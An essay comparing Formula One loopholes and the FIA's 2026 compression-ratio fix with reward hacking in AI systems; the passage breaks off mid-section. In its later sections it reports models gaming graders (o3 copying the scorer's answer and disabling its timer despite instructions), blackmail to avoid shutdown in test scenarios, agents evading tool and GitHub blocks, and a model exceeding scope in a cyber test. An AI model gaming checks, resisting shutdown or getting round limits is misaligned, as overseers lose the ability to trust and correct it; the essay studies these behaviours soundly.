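# Where the comparison between Formula One loopholes and AI optimizers breaks down

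## What does the comparison with Formula One claim?

Formula One is the top class of international single-seater motor racing. Its teams design and build their own cars, race them around the world for most of the year, and earn points toward two world titles, one for drivers and one for constructors. The Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA) organises the championship and writes its rules. The technical regulations, which govern how a team may build its car, run to more than 250 pages in the FIA's *Section C* (2026) and cover details as small as the minimum weight of a piston (350 grams).

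The rules serve purposes that no instrument can measure, such as close racing and costs that a new entrant can afford, but engineers only have to satisfy the text and the tests. A team may therefore gain a lot from a loophole, which is a way to satisfy a rule as written while defeating its purpose. When the FIA dislikes a loophole, it issues a patch, which changes the rule or the test that enforces it so that the known trick stops working. Teams then look for new loopholes. Nikolas Tombazis, the FIA's single-seater director, told reporters he thinks some of this is unavoidable under new regulations, since perhaps 15 or 20 people at the FIA deal with the rules while each team has 200 or 300 looking for performance (PlanetF1, *Why FIA has given power unit manufacturers August deadline*).

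People who build AI systems have a similar problem. Much of modern AI comes from an optimizer, which is anything that searches for the option that scores best on some measure. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things and receives a score, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The score is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Sometimes the program gets a high score by exploiting a loophole in the scoring instead of doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking.

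A famous case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. Researchers at OpenAI trained a program to maximize those points, expecting it to learn to race. Instead, it learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same few targets each time they reappeared, catching fire and ramming other boats. According to idvorkin-ai-tools' *Specification Gaming*, the program scored roughly 20% higher than human players and never finished a race. The game had not malfunctioned. Players who score well usually race well too, but the program found a way to score highly without racing.

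DeepMind's safety researchers keep a list of such cases. Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026) describes one in which simulated creatures bred for speed grew very tall and gained speed by falling over. Another entry is a game-playing program that made invalid moves far away on the board, causing its opponents to run out of memory and crash. Chatbots show the fault in a less dramatic form. In a press story relayed by Simanaitis Says (2026), Nan Jiang, who studies reinforcement learning at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, complains of answers that put attractive bullet points ahead of content.

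In both Formula One and AI, somebody writes down a rule or a score, a determined search finds what the wording left open, and somebody repairs the wording. The comparison has no founding text or particular author, which may be why people can draw opposite lessons from it. Some conclude that rules can be repaired, and others that rules always fail. Both sides can draw on a recent dispute over engines.

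### The compression-ratio dispute of 2026

In a racing engine, a piston squeezes fuel and air together before they burn. The compression ratio is the volume inside the cylinder when the piston is at the bottom, divided by the volume that remains when the piston is at the top. A higher ratio means the mixture is squeezed more, which gives more power from the same fuel. Speedcafe reports that new engine rules for 2026 cut the maximum from 18:1 to 16:1, partly to attract new entrants such as Audi and Cadillac. The FIA's *Amendments to 2026 F1 Regulations* calls the limit one of the key targets of the rule set.

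The distances involved are tiny. If *s* is the length of the piston's stroke and *h* is the height of the space left above it (treating that space as a flat disc as wide as the cylinder), the ratio is

(*s* + *h*) / *h*.

The regulations fix the cylinder's diameter at 80 mm, which makes the stroke about 53 mm in a 1.6-litre engine with six cylinders. A compression ratio of 16 then leaves a gap of about 3.5 mm, and a ratio of 18 leaves about 3.1 mm. So a piston that rises about 0.4 mm higher brings the ratio from 16 back to 18. Metal parts change size when they heat up, and an engine gets very hot on track.

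FIA inspectors, however, checked the ratio on an engine at ambient temperature. When a reporter asked about this, the FIA acknowledged that heat can alter the dimensions and that the rules required no hot measurement. PlanetF1's *F1 2026 engine ‘loophole’ claims* reports that the FIA also said the procedure had not changed when the limit was lowered. That partly explains the trouble, since teams presumably had little reason to beat the test under the looser limit. The general articles of the regulations require a car to comply "at all times during a Competition", but the limit applied to the ratio as measured cold, so an engine that ran at 17:1 in the race could comply throughout.

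Over the winter, rivals came to suspect that Mercedes had built such an engine. It would have taken deliberate design, because heat ordinarily lowers the ratio, as Noble notes in *F1 moves to ban engine tricks and brings new test forward*. Accounts of the supposed method differ. GPblog's *Political power play in F1* describes parts that expand when warm and push the piston closer to the top of the cylinder. F1VILÁG's *Véget érhet a Mercedes kettős égésterének története* (2026), a Hungarian article that relays Italian press reports, describes a double combustion chamber. Estimates of the gain also differ. Noble reports that rivals put it at up to 13 horsepower, or three to four tenths of a second a lap, while the Mercedes team principal, Toto Wolff, said a couple of horsepower at best.

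Noble treats the trick as an established fact. Coch is more careful in *FIA closes compression ratio loophole with F1 2026 rule change*, and probably right to be. Mercedes never explicitly denied the trick, and nobody conclusively proved it. AP's *FIA revises engine rules amid Mercedes compression ratio saga* reports that Mercedes maintained its engine was fully legal. Tombazis told reporters that nobody at the FIA had ever taken the position that a manufacturer was doing something illegal. His complaint was that everyone had agreed in 2022 to keep the ratio at 16:1, but it had since become obvious that the wording of the rules left ways to exceed it.

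The FIA put a change to a vote of the five engine manufacturers, itself and the sport's commercial arm, with six of the seven votes needed to pass. Its first proposal, which the FIA's *Formula 1 Power Unit Advisory Committee* announced, would have added a second measurement at 130°C from 1 August 2026. Tombazis explained the delay as a matter of fairness, since manufacturers had spent time and effort on designs that broke no rule. The version that passed, at the end of February, came in sooner and changed more:

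- Until 31 May 2026, inspectors measure the ratio on a cold engine only.
- From 1 June to 31 December 2026, the engine must stay within 16:1 both cold and at 130°C.
- From 2027, only the measurement at 130°C counts.

Along with the June test, the revised article bans any component or arrangement that raises the ratio above 16:1 in a working engine, whether it was designed to do so or merely "functions to increase" the ratio. A hot test replaces one measurement with a better one, but an ingenious engineer can look for ways around that too. The ban applies to what a part does, whatever the instruments show, so it comes much closer to the purpose of the limit. In the April 2026 issue, though, the ban appears in the clause for June to December of that year, alongside the double test.

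Mercedes did not oppose the compromise. According to Autosport, it wanted to keep the cold test, which stayed for 2026. Wolff accused the other manufacturers of seeking a hot-only test so that their own engines could exceed the limit when cold. The test will be hot-only from 2027. An ordinary engine loses compression as it warms, so its designers can now start above 16:1 and let heat bring the ratio down, which Noble expects to help them catch up. Coch sees this as the reverse of the old grey area. If so, it is fairly harmless, because a higher ratio in a cold engine gives a car no advantage in a race.

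A more awkward problem is that the 130°C test may still be too cool. In PlanetF1's *Bernie Collins questions FIA compression ratio test as engine temperature gap emerges*, Collins, a former Formula One strategist, estimates that the engines run at about 350 or 400 degrees. If that is right, 130°C is itself a proxy, closer to racing conditions than a cold garage but still far from them, and an engine whose compression ratio rises between 130°C and its running temperature would pass.

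Race results changed little in June. Mercedes had won all five grands prix before the new test took effect, according to Crash.net's *Mercedes faces F1 engine loophole ban for Monaco GP*. F1 Oversteer, citing BBC Sport, had already reported that, according to insiders, the Mercedes engine was under the limit when the FIA tested it both cold and hot. Monaco was the first race under the double test, and Mercedes' *Barcelona Is a Real Test of a Car* (2026) opens with the team's "success in Monaco". By mid-November, Mercedes driver Kimi Antonelli was world champion, and TheJudge13's *Mercedes cheating claims resurface after Antonelli's championship triumph* (2026) reports that the old questions had returned.

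These results have several possible explanations. The engine may never have exceeded 16:1, or it may have done so with a gain as small as Wolff said. Mercedes may simply have had the best car. The test may also have missed a violation. F1VILÁG reports that inspectors could not safely work on an engine at 130°C, so they had to let the cylinder head cool before measuring it, and that the approved tolerance would have allowed 16.7:1. The article says it is no surprise that they found nothing irregular. It also says the FIA and the manufacturers have agreed on a sensor inside the combustion chamber that will measure the ratio live from 2027. None of this is official. If it is accurate, the 2026 hot test measured engines that had cooled, and the FIA is already preparing a second fix.

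A second measure had an unintended result in the same season. The FIA ranks the manufacturers' combustion engines and grants extra development to those that fall behind. *Mercedes, Ferrari poised for surprise F1 engine free-kick* (Waterworth, 2026) reported that the first ranking, after five rounds that Mercedes had dominated, made Red Bull Ford the benchmark and gave Mercedes an upgrade. The final assessment of the year left that order at the top unchanged, and the FIA plans to measure differently in 2027, according to *Flawed Formula* (Hunt, 2026). The ranking may have been correct, since a winning car need not have the best engine, but a scheme meant to help manufacturers that had fallen behind still helped the champions.

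### Matching the parts

The comparison pairs each part of the dispute with something in AI.

| Part | In the dispute | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-maker | The FIA | The developer who sets the task and the scoring, or sometimes a regulator |
| Purpose | Engines that newcomers would be willing to compete against | What the developer and the users actually want |
| Rule | No more than 16:1 | An instruction, a constraint or a scoring rule |
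| Test | A measurement on a cold engine | The score in training, or an evaluation before release |
| Engineer | The manufacturer's designers | The optimizer |
| Race | The hot engine on track | Use in the world |
| Patch | The hot test and the ban on function | A corrected score, an added test, a new instruction |

The comparison fits best where behavior during testing differs from behavior in use. An engine that stays within the limit in the garage but exceeds it on track closely resembles a model that behaves well under evaluation but differently in use. In both cases, the rule-maker sees only how the system behaves during testing.

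The comparison is less exact in other respects. Racing engineers are judged by a measure nobody disputes, finishing ahead of the other cars, and the technical regulations limit how they may pursue it. They find loopholes in those limits, whereas the CoastRunners program found one in the score itself. The racing equivalent would be teams parking their cars and revving the engines because the FIA awarded the championship for something like engine noise. In this respect, reward hacking is a more basic failure than anything in the Mercedes affair, which is more like an AI system getting around a restriction while pursuing a reasonable goal.

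"The optimizer" is also ambiguous. It can mean a model, which searches for ways to complete its task; the training, which searches among possible models for one that scores well; or the company, whose staff look for ways to top a benchmark or satisfy a regulator cheaply. From here on, it means the model together with the training that shapes it, and not the company. This makes the comparison harder to sustain, but evidence about companies would obscure the question in doubt, which is whether a model or a training process resembles a racing team. An AI company resembles one in obvious ways, since it is a group of people who have rivals and a reputation and answer to the law.

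### Two arguments from one record

Those who find the comparison reassuring can put their case like this:

1. Formula One engineers are capable optimizers, and for decades they have found loopholes in the technical regulations.
2. The FIA closes the loopholes it dislikes, often after a team has already profited.
3. The sport has come through this in good health, and most of its rules still do what their writers intended.
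4. AI systems that exploit gaps in their goals and rules are relevantly like those engineers, and the people who patch the gaps are relevantly like the FIA.
5. So repeated patching will keep exploitation by AI systems tolerable as well.

Those who take it as a warning start from the same history:

1. The FIA has expert staff, long experience, access to the cars and the power to punish.
2. Teams go on finding loopholes all the same, and every patch becomes fresh text for them to search.
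3. AI systems search at least as hard as racing teams do, and the people who write rules for them are no better placed than the FIA.
4. So written rules and tests for AI will always be beaten.

The two sides hardly disagree about racing, but the reassuring argument is about whether the championship survives, while the warning argument is about whether the rule does. The 2026 dispute can support either one. It supports the reassuring argument because manufacturers with a great deal of money at risk settled it by a vote in a few months, and nobody was hurt. It supports the warning argument because, if there was an illicit advantage, Mercedes had it for five races, and in November, five months after the hot test began, the FIA still seemed to be working out how to measure a hot engine.

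Supporters of the warning can also cite examples other than engines. Inspectors test a rear wing's stiffness by putting a set load on a set point, but air at speed loads and twists the whole wing, so designers can build a wing that passes the test and still flexes on track. F1 Chronicle's *Why Loopholes Keep Beating The F1 Rulebook* describes this case and adds that the FIA toughened its wing tests again during 2025. Rule changes also do not always close a loophole for good. Crash.net's *McLaren ‘surprised’ as Mercedes finds way to revive banned F1 engine trick* (2026) reports that Mercedes surprised McLaren in July 2026 with a way to bring back an engine trick that an earlier ban had ended.

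But "always" is too strong, even for racing. Limits that every team respects don't make news. In 2026, for example, no team ignored the limit on cylinder width and built one 90 mm across. A fair count would include the hundreds of articles that gave no trouble, but the warning argument rests on the handful that were contested. The rival argument has a selection problem too, because Formula One is a series that lasted, and a sport ruined by loopholes would not be around to serve as the example.

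Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) draw a similar parallel on a larger scale, comparing AI systems that exploit their objectives with companies that look for gaps in the law. Here the company replaces the engineer, the legislature replaces the FIA, and profit replaces lap time. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* takes the idea of a badly specified goal from AI safety research and applies it to legal rules, including AI regulations that use computing power as a proxy for how much oversight a system needs. According to Simanaitis Says, Wei Liu, a doctoral student at King's College London, and his team built 72 simulated rule environments to test whether AI would game laws as it games its training. Just under half reproduced real rules in which people had found loopholes that lawmakers later closed.

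People who write about law are divided in the same way. *Can we rely on law* warns that frontier models are very good at finding legal loopholes and that legal systems repair them slowly, but it is on the whole optimistic that law can keep up. Law is in one way a closer match to AI than racing is, since it governs the whole of society rather than a sport. Racing has the advantage of being small, with the rule, the test, the suspected trick and the date of the patch all on record, so we can ask what made the outcome bearable in each case.

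### When an analogy carries weight

An argument from analogy infers a shared outcome from shared features, and it is good only if those features produce the outcome. Formula One and AI development both employ clever engineers at great expense, but nothing about loopholes follows from that. To use racing as evidence, we have to explain why patching loopholes has been tolerable there, then look for the same causes in AI. A difference between the two fields is a disanalogy that weakens the conclusion only if it affects one of those causes.

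If AI lacks whatever makes loopholes tolerable in racing, premise 4 of the reassuring argument fails, and racing gives no ground for comfort about AI. But this difference would not show that rules for AI must fail, because a developer may have means that the FIA lacks, such as retraining the system that exploits a loophole.

Five features of racing may mark where the comparison with AI optimizers breaks down, and the Mercedes affair shows each of them. The first is shared norms: Tombazis could appeal to what everyone had meant by the limit in 2022, and this carried some weight even with manufacturers who stood to lose by it. The second is a fixed schedule. Manufacturers had to submit their engine designs for approval by 1 March and the races had set dates, so the FIA could choose a day to close the loophole and everyone could prepare. The third is the small number of competitors. Only five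 companies built engines, and four of them had good reason to complain about the fifth, which is largely how the matter came to light.

The fourth difference is inspection. The hot test was clumsy, but officials could take an engine, warm it up and measure it. The last difference is the stakes. The worst possible outcome was that the wrong team might win some races, and Tombazis said the matter did not deserve months of excitement. Few people would say that about every loophole a capable AI system might find.

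AI optimizers can also improve much faster than racing engineers. Much the same engineers will work on the 2026 and 2027 engines, gaining one season of experience in between. But an AI developer who fixes a loophole in a score this year may face a far stronger optimizer next year, which has no precedent in decades of racing.

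## Do AI systems accept what a rule is for, as racing engineers do?

When Tombazis appealed to what everyone had meant by the compression limit, he assumed that its purpose would matter even to people who had found a way around its wording. Whether such an appeal would work on an AI system depends on three things that are easy to confuse. The first is knowing what a rule is for. The second is caring enough about that purpose not to defeat it when the rule's wording would allow that. The third is accepting the referee's authority, which means leaving the measuring instruments alone, arguing through the proper channels, and complying after losing the argument.

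A person can understand a rule's purpose and obey the rule without agreeing with that purpose. Racing engineers are a lot like a tax adviser who understands exactly why a legislature wrote a provision and has no sympathy for it, but still files an honest return and pays after losing in court.

### What racing engineers share with the FIA

The engineers know what the rules are for. The preamble to the FIA's *General Regulatory Provisions* (2026) lists eight objectives, including safety, sporting fairness, competitive balance and the long-term finances of the teams. Some people have worked both for teams and on the rules. Tombazis designed cars for Ferrari before he joined the FIA, and Ross Brawn, whose team won both world titles in 2009, later oversaw the development of the 2022 rules.

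It is harder to show that racing engineers care what a rule is for. Adrian Newey, one of the sport's most successful designers, said many years ago that there is no regulation about the spirit of the regulations. The Race's *Why the spirit of the regulations does exist in F1* quotes him to argue that there now is one, in effect. But his remark still describes a designer's job well, because a designer who gave up a legal advantage out of respect for the spirit of a rule would lose races to a rival who didn't.

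The rule book has moved some way from Newey's position. An article in the 2022 aerodynamic rules named close racing as an important objective and let the FIA ask teams for relevant information. Article A9.4.3 of the 2026 provisions is broader. It requires the FIA, the stewards and the FIA's courts to interpret all the regulations in a way that treats competitors equally and furthers the eight objectives. But Article A9.4.4 gives the stewards and the courts the final say on what a rule means, so the FIA's technical staff cannot settle a dispute by announcing that a car violates the purpose of the rules. The objectives can also conflict. The last is to preserve the innovation and engineering challenge of Formula One, and a designer with an ingenious reading of an article can fairly claim to be serving it.

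Tombazis told The Race that the statement of intent was there to correct rules that had gone wrong. He did not want the power to ban a car solely for defeating the rules' purpose, and his reasons were practical. A car leaves disturbed air behind it, which makes it hard for another car to follow closely. To ban a car for this, the FIA would have to simulate the airflow and defend the result. Engineers also need to know beforehand what they may build. He said the stated purpose gives the FIA "a sort of moral high ground" when it asks to change the wording of a rule.

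Under the voting system that Formula One adopted in 2020, an immediate rule change needed 28 of 30 votes, which meant that eight of the ten teams had to support it. Before then, all ten had to. Teams can vote for a change without caring about close racing. If one team is dominating, as The Race points out, it probably isn't hard to persuade eight of its rivals to vote against whatever makes it fast.

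### The double diffuser

A diffuser is the upward-sloping section at the back of a car's floor. Air rushing under the car expands into it, which lowers the pressure beneath the car and presses the car harder onto the track. This force, called downforce, lets the car corner faster. New rules for 2009 restricted the diffuser and other parts, with the aim of halving downforce.

Three teams (Brawn, Toyota and Williams) found that the wording still allowed openings where floor surfaces at different heights met. Air passed through them into a second channel above the first. This gave the diffuser much more volume than the rule-makers expected, and the cars recovered much of the downforce they were supposed to lose.

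RaceFans, a motor racing news site, retells Brawn's later account. Months before the season, when Honda still owned his team, he told a meeting of the sport's technical working group that, judging by his own car, the new rules would not halve downforce. He asked whether the others wanted to revisit them, and several accused him of scaremongering. Brawn had been careful not to describe the double diffuser, and he recalled thinking "thank god for that" when they rebuffed him. His team won both championships. Its rivals tried to have the device banned, failed, and then copied it.

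This is Brawn's own account, and it flatters him. It shows that he knew the purpose of the rules, was willing to say that they weren't achieving it, and left the decision to the group. But he doesn't seem to have cared much about that purpose, or he would have brought the drawings. His rivals' behavior is better evidence of respect for authority, because they accepted a decision that hurt them. They thought the part was illegal, lost the argument, and then built their own.

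A team today can also ask the FIA whether a trick is allowed, but Article A9.5 requires it to describe the interpretation it intends to adopt, with drawings or calculations where appropriate, and to explain how it expects this to affect the championship and its own performance. The FIA answers in writing with its reasons and may send the answer to the other teams without the confidential details. The answer is only advisory. So are technical directives, the notes in which the FIA tells teams how it interprets an existing rule or will check compliance with it.

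Teams have a selfish reason to ask the FIA, because they don't want to spend money on something it will soon ban. Jody Egginton, then technical director of the AlphaTauri team, told RaceFans in 2021 that a team that finds a loophole has to decide whether to exploit it or get it closed. He thought the choice had been obvious in 2009.

It is clearer that teams accept the FIA's authority than that they share the purpose of its rules. Under Article A1.3.1, anyone who takes part in the championship agrees to follow the rules and submits to the FIA's power to enforce them. Even if teams dislike this, wanting to keep racing is enough to make them remove a part from the car when they lose a dispute over it.

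### When people reach for a loophole

Psychologists have begun to study loopholes in ordinary life, and their findings fit racing well. One of the researchers, for example, had told a child to put a tablet down, and the child laid it on the table and kept watching the movie. The paper *Loopholes* reports three studies. The first found that loopholes are widespread and that people exploit them most often with equals or with those above them. In the second, people reliably distinguished loophole behavior from both compliance and open defiance. The third found that people expect others to use a loophole when the two parties' goals conflict and refusing outright has bad consequences.

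A racing team meets both conditions because it wants a faster car than the FIA would like, and open refusal would get it excluded. The third study measured people's predictions about others, not actual behavior, but the prediction describes Formula One closely.

For an AI model, the second condition often holds during training. A model that honestly reports that it could not do a task gets no reward, while one that cheats undetected may get full reward. The first condition is more doubtful. The paper argues that current machines do not willfully misunderstand anyone, any more than a bridge that falls down is lazy. This is a fair description of the CoastRunners program, which had no concept of a race, but recent language models do have such concepts.

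### Models that know they are cheating

METR, a nonprofit, tests how well advanced AI models handle software and research tasks. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) focuses on o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. One task asked o3 to write a program that would do a calculation very fast. The scoring code had already computed the correct answer for comparison, so o3 wrote a program that found this answer in the running scorer and returned it. The program also disabled a step that the timer relied on, so it seemed to take almost no time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

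On some other tasks, o3 consistently judged its cheating to be what the user wanted, so it only sometimes recognized that cheating went against the user's wishes. Its answers after the fact are also weaker evidence of what it knew while cheating than reasoning recorded at the time. But OpenAI ran a METR classifier over 2,752 past queries to o3, and METR read the written reasoning it flagged and found the model reasoning about how to cheat.

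METR also tested whether telling o3 not to cheat helps. It added different instructions to the same task, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. Rogero (2026) reprints the percentages in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, and they correspond to these counts.

| Instruction added to the task | Runs with a plan to cheat, out of 20 |
|---|---|
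| None | 16 |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 |
| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| Take no shortcuts, because researchers fighting Alzheimer's disease will use the result | 14 |

With only 20 runs of each, the differences between the rows mean little, but the cheating rate is high in every row. A model that cheats after someone has told it not to is disobeying rather than exploiting a loophole. A racing team doing the same would read the new technical regulations, agree that they banned its engine, and race it anyway.

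These numbers come from a task on which o3 was especially prone to cheat. It cheated in 0.7% of runs across HCAST, a broader set of METR's tasks. The rate was more than 43 times higher on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks where the model could often read the scoring code. METR also concedes that the Alzheimer's story was contrived and that o3 may have recognized this.

METR pays human experts to do the same tasks it gives the models and rewards them for good scores, and it knows of only one who cheated the way the models do. The experts also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, but they rarely used them.

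This still happens with newer models. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from 2026, tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a METR coding test.

Whether a model understood the rule it broke matters for fixing the problem. A clearer rule should help if the model misunderstood the original, but better wording alone won't do much if the model understood the rule and broke it anyway. The model's understanding doesn't affect whether the test result is valid. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, points out that a test stops measuring what it should whenever a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended.

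### Whose approval does training teach?

A model might have accurate information about what its developers want and still be guided by something else. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how far models are guided by the grader, the automatic process that scores their answers. This is difficult because a model guided by the grader and a model guided by its developers' intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

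The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore separated what the grader rewarded from what OpenAI's leadership preferred. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership preferred honesty; the other set reversed these preferences. They used documents instead of stating the preferences in a prompt because a model might disbelieve such a prompt or recognize it as a test. Then they gave both copies a coding task that a model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

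The models were snapshots of o3 from partway through its reinforcement learning, without any safety training. In an earlier snapshot, the copy that believed the grader rewarded task completion broke its promise 40% of the time, against 24% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. In a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78. Released models also get safety training, so these figures do not describe the o3 that people used, but they suggest that this kind of reinforcement learning makes a model's behavior depend more on what it believes the grader rewards.

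The late snapshot resembles a racing team in one respect. An engine designer who builds for a cold test is also trying to pass the inspector's test rather than serve its purpose. But the FIA controls the test, and when it decides that the test measures the wrong thing, the teams accept that decision. The late snapshot put its test ahead of the people who had built that test.

### Cheating with permission

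Racing engineers look for loopholes all year, and nobody expects this to make them dishonest. AI models may be different. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a paper on models that learn to cheat during training. According to Rogero's summary, learning to reward hack drastically increased other misconduct, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behavior from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

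Telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed, which researchers call inoculation prompting, worked better. The model may cheat just as much in training, but the misconduct spreads less to other situations. Rogero notes that nobody understands very well why this works. A plausible explanation is that rewarding a model for cheating teaches it to defy the people in charge, unless they have allowed the cheating, in which case it learns to follow instructions.

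If that is right, Formula One has something like inoculation built in. Everyone knows that a designer's job is to read the rules for advantage, so a designer who finds a double diffuser hasn't betrayed anyone and has no reason to conclude that rules in general don't matter. This permission also has clear limits. A team may interpret a rule as cleverly as it likes, but it may not tamper with the FIA's measuring equipment, and it must give up a trick once the FIA changes the rule to ban it.

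A model given permission to reward hack differs from a racing designer in several ways. The model may get its score by rewriting the test, which goes beyond anything racing permits. Developers also give the permission only during training and want the model to behave well once it is removed, whereas a designer works under the same understanding from year to year. And a designer joins the team as an adult with settled habits, while training forms the model's habits at the same time as it rewards cheating. Højmark and colleagues describe this technique, called inoculation, as only a partial remedy that can still leave a model behaving badly in new situations.

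### Teaching the reasons

Developers may be able to train AI systems to care about what a rule is for, which the FIA has never tried to do with its competitors. The nearest thing in AI to the FIA's preamble is Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, a long description of the values and behavior that the company intends for its Claude models. The FIA's objectives guide the people who interpret and enforce the rules, but Anthropic also uses the constitution to train the models it describes. Anthropic acknowledges in the document that Claude's behavior may not always match it.

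Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested how best to teach a model such values. They used fictional situations in which a model could pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases, averaged over three kinds of scenario. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations, which lowered the rate only to 15%. Training it instead on responses that also reasoned about ethics and values lowered the rate to about 3%.

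In the most interesting training set, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI, and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This set worked as well as the best of the others with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behavior. Training directly on cases close to the test improved the test result but not behavior in held-out audits. So a model can learn something from reasons that it doesn't learn from copying the right action.

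But this evidence is about blackmail and sabotage in invented stories, and it comes mostly from older models. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack when its training encourages it.

Seven months later, Jack Lindsey, who studies what happens inside Claude at the same company, gave a gloomier view in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' result that some training carries over to unfamiliar situations, since Lindsey's point is that much of it doesn't. A developer who has taught a model to care about a purpose in one setting therefore cannot assume it will care about that purpose in another.

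### Which of the three is missing?

Capable models usually know what a rule is for, at least when asked. They do not reliably care about that purpose, but neither do racing engineers, and Formula One has managed for decades even so. Models and engineers differ in whether they accept the referee's authority, and that difference weakens the comparison.

Several cases from 2026 show the problem outside METR's tests. Rogero recounts that when the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site that hosts software, their AI agents tried other commands to get around the block. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages and working around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic found minimal real-world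 impact in these cases.

A more serious incident occurred when the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. It is also unusually hard to learn where to stop in a task that consists of breaking into things. Still, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incident only partly to poor security, and also to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

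Models don't always ignore authority; on most of METR's tasks, for example, o3 did not cheat. But models are least reliable when obeying means failing at the task, whereas racing teams accept a ruling even when it loses them a championship. The FIA can publish a new rule and expect the teams to rebuild their cars, but an AI developer who writes a new instruction may also have to close the old loophole or retrain the model, and then check whether it has found another.

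## Can rules be revised fast enough without a racing season?

AI developers need time to close a loophole, retrain the model and look for the next one. Formula One's calendar gives the FIA time to revise its rules. A season has at most 24 race meetings, so a loophole that stays open all year helps a team only on those weekends. Between races and over the winter, the FIA can measure engines, consult the teams and draft new wording while no team is scoring points. The training and use of an AI system continue without such breaks unless someone imposes them.

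### How the FIA changes a rule

Each set of regulations covers one calendar year, and under the FIA's general provisions it carries over to the next unless the FIA amends it. An amendment normally goes through an advisory committee and the F1 Commission, where the teams vote alongside the FIA and Formula One Management, the sport's commercial arm. It then needs approval from the World Motor Sport Council, an FIA body.

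The teams have less power to block a change than they used to. According to Autosport's *Two key changes in F1's Concorde Governance Agreement explained*, an ordinary majority in the Commission now requires the FIA, Formula One Management and four of the 11 teams, instead of six. A supermajority requires six teams instead of eight. Immediate changes used to need eight teams, so they presumably need six now. Manufacturers vote separately on engine rules, which is how the compression-ratio compromise passed.

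The FIA can act faster when safety is at stake. It can amend any rule for safety reasons with the Council's approval alone, and it can issue a binding document requiring urgent action to protect people at the track. A technical directive is also quick, but it is only advisory, so a team that disagrees can ignore it and risk the stewards ruling against it.

In 2026, the FIA used several of these routes. After taking data from the first three races, the FIA (2026) changed the rules on energy use from the Miami race onward, for example by cutting the maximum recharge in qualifying from 8 to 7 megajoules. It tested new race-start procedures at Miami before adopting them. By 25 June, the FIA's *Regulations* page listed Issue 19 of that year's technical regulations, though many of those issues came out before the season began. At its mid-year meeting, the Council also ratified changes for the next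 two seasons, as Formula 1's *FIA's WMSC ratifies F1 regulatory changes for 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports.

### How long loopholes stay open

Four well-known cases give an idea of how long a team can use a trick once its rivals know or suspect it.

| Trick | First raced | Time in use | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brabham fan car | 1978 | One race | Protests and a decision by the governing body |
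| Double diffuser | 2009 | Two seasons | New wording for 2011 |
| Mercedes dual-axis steering | 2020 | One season | New wording for 2021 |
| Mercedes compression ratio (suspected) | 2026 | Five races | A hot test from 1 June |

The fan car's large rear fan cooled the engine and also pressed the car onto the track by sucking air from underneath it. The car won its only race, in Sweden. Motor Sport's *The Brabham-Alfa Romeo fan* recounts that the Swedish stewards rejected the protests against it, and that Lotus and Tyrrell took theirs as far as Paris before withdrawing them. The car's designer, Gordon Murray, later told Motor Sport that nobody ever banned it. He had told the inspectors openly that more than half of the air went through the radiator, and they came to the factory to measure the airflow.

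Dual-axis steering let a Mercedes driver change the angle of the front wheels by pushing or pulling the steering wheel. The FIA prohibited it for 2021 but let Mercedes use it for the whole of 2020.

The longest-lived trick also had the FIA's consent. Autosport's *The double diffuser that triggered an F1 development race* explains that the FIA allowed double diffusers through 2010 because every team had spent resources on building them. Out of fairness to Mercedes, the FIA first proposed an August date for the hot test, six races later than the date it settled on. So these durations are a poor measure of how fast the FIA can move. Around the time of the Japanese race in the same season, it banned another qualifying trick, which Mercedes and Red Bull had used for extra speed at the end of a lap, according to *Mercedes faces F1 engine loophole ban for Monaco GP*. The sport can wait because the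 other teams lose only points when a rival has an unfair advantage.

The table also leaves out every trick that rivals never noticed. Some of those may have lasted much longer.

### What teams do when the rules change

Management researchers like to study motor racing because rule changes arrive on known dates and the results are public. Aversa and Guillotin (2018), in *Firm technological responses to regulatory changes*, studied the hybrid cars that manufacturers raced in the top class at Le Mans from 2012 to 2015. The rule-makers made large and small changes during that period, some tightening the rules and others loosening them. Teams learned of each change about two years before it took effect.

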